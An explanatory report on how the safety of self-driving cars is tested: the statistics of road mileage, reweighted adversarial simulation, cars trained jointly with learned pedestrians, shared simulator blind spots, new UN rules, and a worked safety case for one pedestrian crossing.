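n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

miles. Showing that something happens less than once in X miles therefore takes about 3X miles in which it never happens.

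Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to US road deaths. They imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The second and third rows of the table come from applying the same formula to their figures for injuries and crashes.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
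| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

Waymo's driverless cars had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but that took years of public service and spanned many versions of the software.

One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the maker would have to wait for 96 deaths to get within 20% of the true rate. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100 cars.

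*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares three estimates of the distance needed to show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. RAND, the research organisation that published Kalra and Paddock's report, estimated 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Volvo's figure was 5 billion for 50%, and Mobileye's was 30 billion for 99.9%. According to the paper, all three used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. After one death, for example, the usual normal formula gives a range of about −1 to 3 for the expected number of deaths, while an exact calculation gives 0.03 to 5.6. The 275 million figure avoids this problem because its formula is exact for a test with no deaths.

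These calculations assume that the car stays the same, but makers change its software often. In a month, the 100 cars would cover 1.8 million miles, less than half the distance needed for the injury test. A maker that released an update every month could never complete even that test on one version. A fleet of several thousand cars could finish the test much faster, but a fleet that large is usually already carrying the public.

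Miles driven under old software are still evidence of safety if the new version behaves the same way in the situations that affect safety. A maker can support that claim by running both versions on the same recordings and comparing their decisions. This is reasonable for a change to the route planner, but much less convincing for a change to how the car predicts other people, because a slightly different prediction can reverse who goes first, and a recording can't show how the other person would have responded. The release that led Waymo's cars to drive off from stopped school buses was a change to prediction.

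Other people's behaviour may change too. A clean record from a year when drivers were wary of the car is weaker evidence that it will be safe once they have learned to push in front of it.

Minor failures of coordination take less time to measure because they happen more often. If a car gets into a standoff once every 5,000 miles, the 100 cars will have about 12 standoffs a day, and a maker can tell within weeks whether an update has made them more common.

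RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that waiting for complete proof could also mean more deaths overall, because cars allowed onto the road early might improve faster. But a crash by one of these early cars could provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

### Making dangerous encounters common

Scenario-based testing puts the car directly into difficult situations instead of waiting for them to arise. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) contrasts this approach with counting total mileage. These tests can reveal faults, but testers can calculate a crash rate from the results only if they also know how often each situation occurs in traffic.

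In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) began with a model of ordinary traffic, fitted to recordings, that gives the probability of each move a nearby vehicle might make. They then trained a neural network to choose when one of those vehicles should do something dangerous, and with what probability. The rest of the time, the vehicles follow the traffic model.

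To recover the true crash rate, the program gives each test x a weight:

W(x) = product over all steps of P(move | situation) / q(move | situation)

Here P is the probability of the move in ordinary traffic and q is its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the tests that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of tests.

Suppose a driver cuts in sharply in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the car under test crashes in one of every 1,000 such cut-ins. Ordinary traffic would then produce one crash in a million encounters. If the program makes the driver cut in sharply in half of the tests, the car crashes once in 2,000 tests, which is 500 times as often. The tester gives each crash a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated crash rate in ordinary traffic is 0.002/2,000, which is again one in a million.

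Each test in the basic experiment covered 400 metres of simulated highway. The car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests with the learned traffic, compared with 1.6 in ten million with ordinary traffic. The table shows how many tests Feng and colleagues needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, apparently at 90% confidence. In ordinary traffic, that precision requires about 30 crashes.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Learned traffic |
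|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

For the last two rows, the team drove a real Lincoln on empty test tracks in Michigan while software added virtual traffic around it. The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes this as a mixed-reality test. The test used the car's real brakes and steering, and a crash with a virtual vehicle damaged nothing.

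Training the dangerous drivers was difficult because almost every moment of driving is harmless and teaches them nothing. The team removed the harmless moments, which made up 99.3% of the steps in one experiment. The same learning algorithm made no progress when it was trained on all the data. The trained vehicles could work together. In one example, one vehicle cut in ahead of the car while two others closed the gaps behind and beside it, leaving it nowhere to go.

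However, the vehicles must make dangerous moves sparingly. The weights multiply, so if a test makes ten moves each ten times as likely as in real traffic, any crash that follows counts as only one ten-billionth of a crash. A few tests with unusually large weights can then dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that this variation in weights can make the method very inefficient in complex scenes. Earlier, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a few well-chosen dangerous moves were enough to cut the test distance sharply.

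This was not multi-agent training in the strict sense, because the car under test did not learn. The test measured crashes rather than coordination as a whole, so a car that stopped whenever another vehicle came near could do very well. A test for the narrow street would also have to reward the simulated drivers for finding standoffs.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test scenes from a very large study of everyday driving so that the set both resembles ordinary traffic and includes its high-risk extremes. The scenes are credible because they start from real events. But if the other drivers only repeat their recorded paths, they can't react to the car being tested, which is the usual weakness of human replay.

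In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) choose scenes for self-play training. One of their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share of cars that reach their destination. It is highest when half of them succeed, so training concentrates on scenes the policy can nearly handle. Choosing scenes by such scores brought the policy to a 99% success rate a billion steps sooner than choosing them at random. But p(1 − p) would be a poor guide for a final safety test, because a nearly finished car is more likely to have rare failures than frequent ones, and the score ranks rare failures low. A scene with one failure in 1,000 scores about 0.001, while one with failures half the time scores 0.25. Koprulu and colleagues also found that earning a high reward and behaving realistically are separate qualities, so a policy that does well in training may not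 be a good stand-in for a person.

### Pedestrians that learn alongside the car

Simulated pedestrians usually follow a script. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) instead trained a car and 12 pedestrians together on a small map with two junctions and six marked crossings.

A program planned each pedestrian's route, and a learned policy controlled only when the pedestrian went or waited. A pedestrian who chose to go would jaywalk (cross away from a marked crossing) with probability 0.25τ, where τ was a personal trait drawn at random between 0 and 1. The car could not observe τ and drove at up to 30 km/h. The program counted a collision whenever the centres of the car and a pedestrian came within 1.5 metres.

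For comparison, the team trained a second car among scripted pedestrians who never waited. They then tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian, in 500 runs each.

| Car | Pedestrians | Reached its destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | Never wait | 65% | 20% |
| Trained alone | Trained with the other car | 65% | 16% |
| Trained with pedestrians | Never wait | 76% | 16% |
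| Trained with pedestrians | Trained with this car | 78% | 14% |

The paper's abstract reports that training together reduced collisions by 30%. That figure compares the top and bottom rows, which differ in both the car and the pedestrians. Among pedestrians who never wait, the jointly trained car reduced collisions by a fifth, from 20% to 16%. Among the learned pedestrians, it reduced them by an eighth, from 16% to 14%. With 500 runs per row, a simple comparison can't rule out chance for either of these smaller differences.

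The second row shows that a maker who tests a car with learned pedestrians could get better results without improving the car. The car trained alone had not changed, but its collision rate fell from 20% to 16% because the pedestrians had learned to keep out of its way. The designers had partly encouraged this by including in the pedestrians' reward a small bonus for waiting near a fast-approaching car.

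The comparison with hand-written drivers is less informative, because even the best of them only steered towards its destination at full throttle. It collided in 33% of runs. A version that also braked for pedestrians ahead did no better, because it couldn't steer around them.

Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so jaywalking was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as using a marked crossing. Yet removing jaywalking altogether lowered the collision rate only from 16% to 15%, apparently because many of the people who would have been hit while jaywalking were hit at marked crossings instead. When half of all crossings were jaywalking, the rate rose to 28%.

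The study also offers a measure that doesn't depend on crashes. Within three metres of a jaywalker, the car averaged 29 km/h, compared with 20 km/h near someone on a marked crossing. A tester can calculate this difference in speed for any driving policy, and a large difference suggests that the policy doesn't account for people stepping out.

Aryan and colleagues see joint training as a way to produce difficult scenes. All their results come from one invented map, and they do not present the 14% as a safety guarantee or claim that real pedestrians behave like theirs. They list trials with people among the next steps.

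### Shared blind spots

A car and its simulated testers can share a mistake if they learned in the same simulator. If the simulator contains no police officers, the car won't learn hand signals and no tester will give one. Reweighting can't correct this, because a situation that the traffic model treats as impossible contributes nothing to the estimated crash rate.

A simulator that omits a rare situation can greatly underestimate the rate of serious collisions. Suppose it estimates one per 100 million miles, and that this is accurate for the situations it includes. Suppose also that cars meet a situation it omits once every 100,000 miles, and that one in 100 of these encounters ends in a serious collision. That adds one collision per 10 million miles, so the true rate is 11 times the estimate.

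The Tartu policies learned to drive around the end of a red-light line because of a blind spot of this kind. A tester trained in the same simulator would not have flagged this, but CARLA, which scores red lights by different rules, counted it as a violation.

A test doesn't have to be realistic to reveal a fault. If a simulated cyclist makes a physically possible swerve and the car hits them although it had room to stop, the maker has something to fix, however rarely real cyclists swerve that way. Realism does matter when the maker calculates a crash rate or treats a lack of crashes as evidence of safety.

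A maker can also have someone else build the testers, using a different simulator and different recordings. If two test programmes each miss one fault in ten, for unrelated reasons, only one fault in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same faults, one in ten still does. This applies cross-play to testing, and it costs much less than driving hundreds of millions of miles. However, two teams may still rely on the same public datasets, so testers built by a separate company are not necessarily independent.

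Makers can also compare simulated people with real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes simulated traffic that reproduces the rate, types and severity of crashes on real roads. Matching these crash statistics is a more demanding check than the realism score used for driving policies. A similar check for pedestrians could compare how often real and simulated people step in front of a car at a given speed and distance.

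Even a perfect match with past traffic cannot fully show how people drive around an automated car, because the recordings mostly show people dealing with other people. The same paper warns that human drivers may behave differently around an automated car. Only trials with live participants, or data from cars already in service, can show how. The tests of the Lincoln on the Michigan tracks could not, because the drivers around it were still software.

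### What regulators and standards ask for

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Makers must have an audited process for managing safety and show that their simulators are credible. They must also keep monitoring and reporting on their cars after release.

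GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first works through national authorities that approve vehicles. The second is for countries, including the United States, that belong to a separate agreement. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the global technical regulation does not automatically become national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to adopt all or part of it. The European Commission (2022) had already issued the European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

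The UN rules contain few fixed tests. In a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts this approach with a single measure of performance.

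The rules do cover coordination. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft covered how cars react to priority vehicles and whether they disrupt traffic unreasonably. But the maker largely chooses the tests that show this. The rules therefore don't set a limit on standoffs, or specify whether a car must be shown to coordinate safely among drivers unlike those it trained with.

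Consumer Reports criticised the draft for comparing the car with a "competent and careful" driver without saying how to measure such a driver. It also warned that safety cases could become self-certification in the United States, where makers vouch for their own vehicles and the regulator mostly intervenes afterwards. It wants independent experts to check the safety cases and makers to report miles driven as well as crashes.

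In its 2024 survey, 79% of adults supported a "vision test" to ensure that driverless cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test could miss many coordination failures. Waymo's cars, for example, detected school buses but misinterpreted them and started moving too early.

Regulators have started to address the limits of simulation. GlobalAutoRegs records an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require makers to document what each simulator covers and where it falls short. This would make those limits easier to discuss, but a maker can list only the ones it knows about. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

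Two voluntary standards help makers decide what a safety case should contain. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Most coordination failures are of this kind. For example, when two cars each wait for the other, nothing is broken. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including its interactions with people. The standards guide makers' reasoning and evidence but don't set a pass mark for coordination.

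Makers of household robots are less able to show that their machines coordinate safely. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, mainly covers physical hazards such as harmful contact and has no general test of how well a robot shares a task or a room with someone. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of key safety standards in research lags behind the technology. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that standards for humanoids working without fences are not nearly ready, although companies plan to deploy such robots within 18 months. It quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in their systems for learning from failures.

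A robot maker needs to test in many homes rather than run a few robots for a long time, because much of the danger depends on the particular home. If a maker tests in 30 randomly chosen homes and finds no serious hazard, up to about one home in ten could still contain one. Showing that fewer than one home in 1,000 contains a serious hazard would take about 3,000 homes with none found.

### A safety case for one crossing

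Suppose a maker wants to claim that its car gives way to people at marked crossings without traffic lights, in one city and in ordinary weather. A safety case would split this claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence and weak point.

| Claim | Evidence before release | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects people near the crossing in time | Track tests with dummies, including some partly hidden by parked vans | Wheelchair users or small children are missing from the tests |
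| It can tell who wants to cross | Recordings of real crossings that the maker kept out of training | People behave differently when the approaching car has no driver |
| It slows early enough for people to understand that it will wait | Trials with volunteers who have never met the car | Volunteers trust the car because they know it is a trial |
| It avoids people even when it has misjudged them | Reweighted tests with learned pedestrians from two separate simulators | Both simulators leave out the same behaviour |
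| It doesn't cause trouble by stopping too readily | Counts of needless stops and of close approaches from behind | Local drivers follow more closely than the test drivers did |

The last claim is necessary because a car that stopped at every empty crossing would satisfy the first four.

Road tests can support the overall claim fairly quickly. To show, for example, that its cars wrongly fail to give way in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, the maker needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A hundred cars with safety drivers, each meeting 20 such pedestrians a day, would reach that number in 15 days, and the maker could repeat the test after every major update. A bad policy would fail much sooner. One afternoon would be enough to reject a car that drove like the Tartu policies, which usually didn't stop for a waiting pedestrian.

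The 15 days have to include enough different crossings, people and times of day, because thirty thousand encounters at three quiet crossings would provide little evidence of safety at a crossing outside a school.

Collisions are harder to rule out. Most people wait if a car fails to stop, so perhaps one failure in 1,000 leads to a collision. At the target rate of one failure in 10,000 encounters, that would be one collision in 10 million encounters. Testing this directly would take the 100 cars about 40 years, so the maker has to rely on an assumption about how carefully people look before they cross. That assumption may become less accurate after release, because people who have seen the cars stop thousands of times may no longer check.

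The safety case should therefore say how the maker will check the claim in service. The car's own records are not enough, because a car that doesn't detect that someone wants to cross won't log a failure. Roadside sensors could supply an independent count, and University of Michigan researchers already use them to record traffic at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit. A fleet of 4,000 cars would have about 80,000 of these encounters a day and, at the target rate, would fail to give way in about eight of them. The maker can commit before release to withdrawing the software if the average over a week exceeds eight failures a day.
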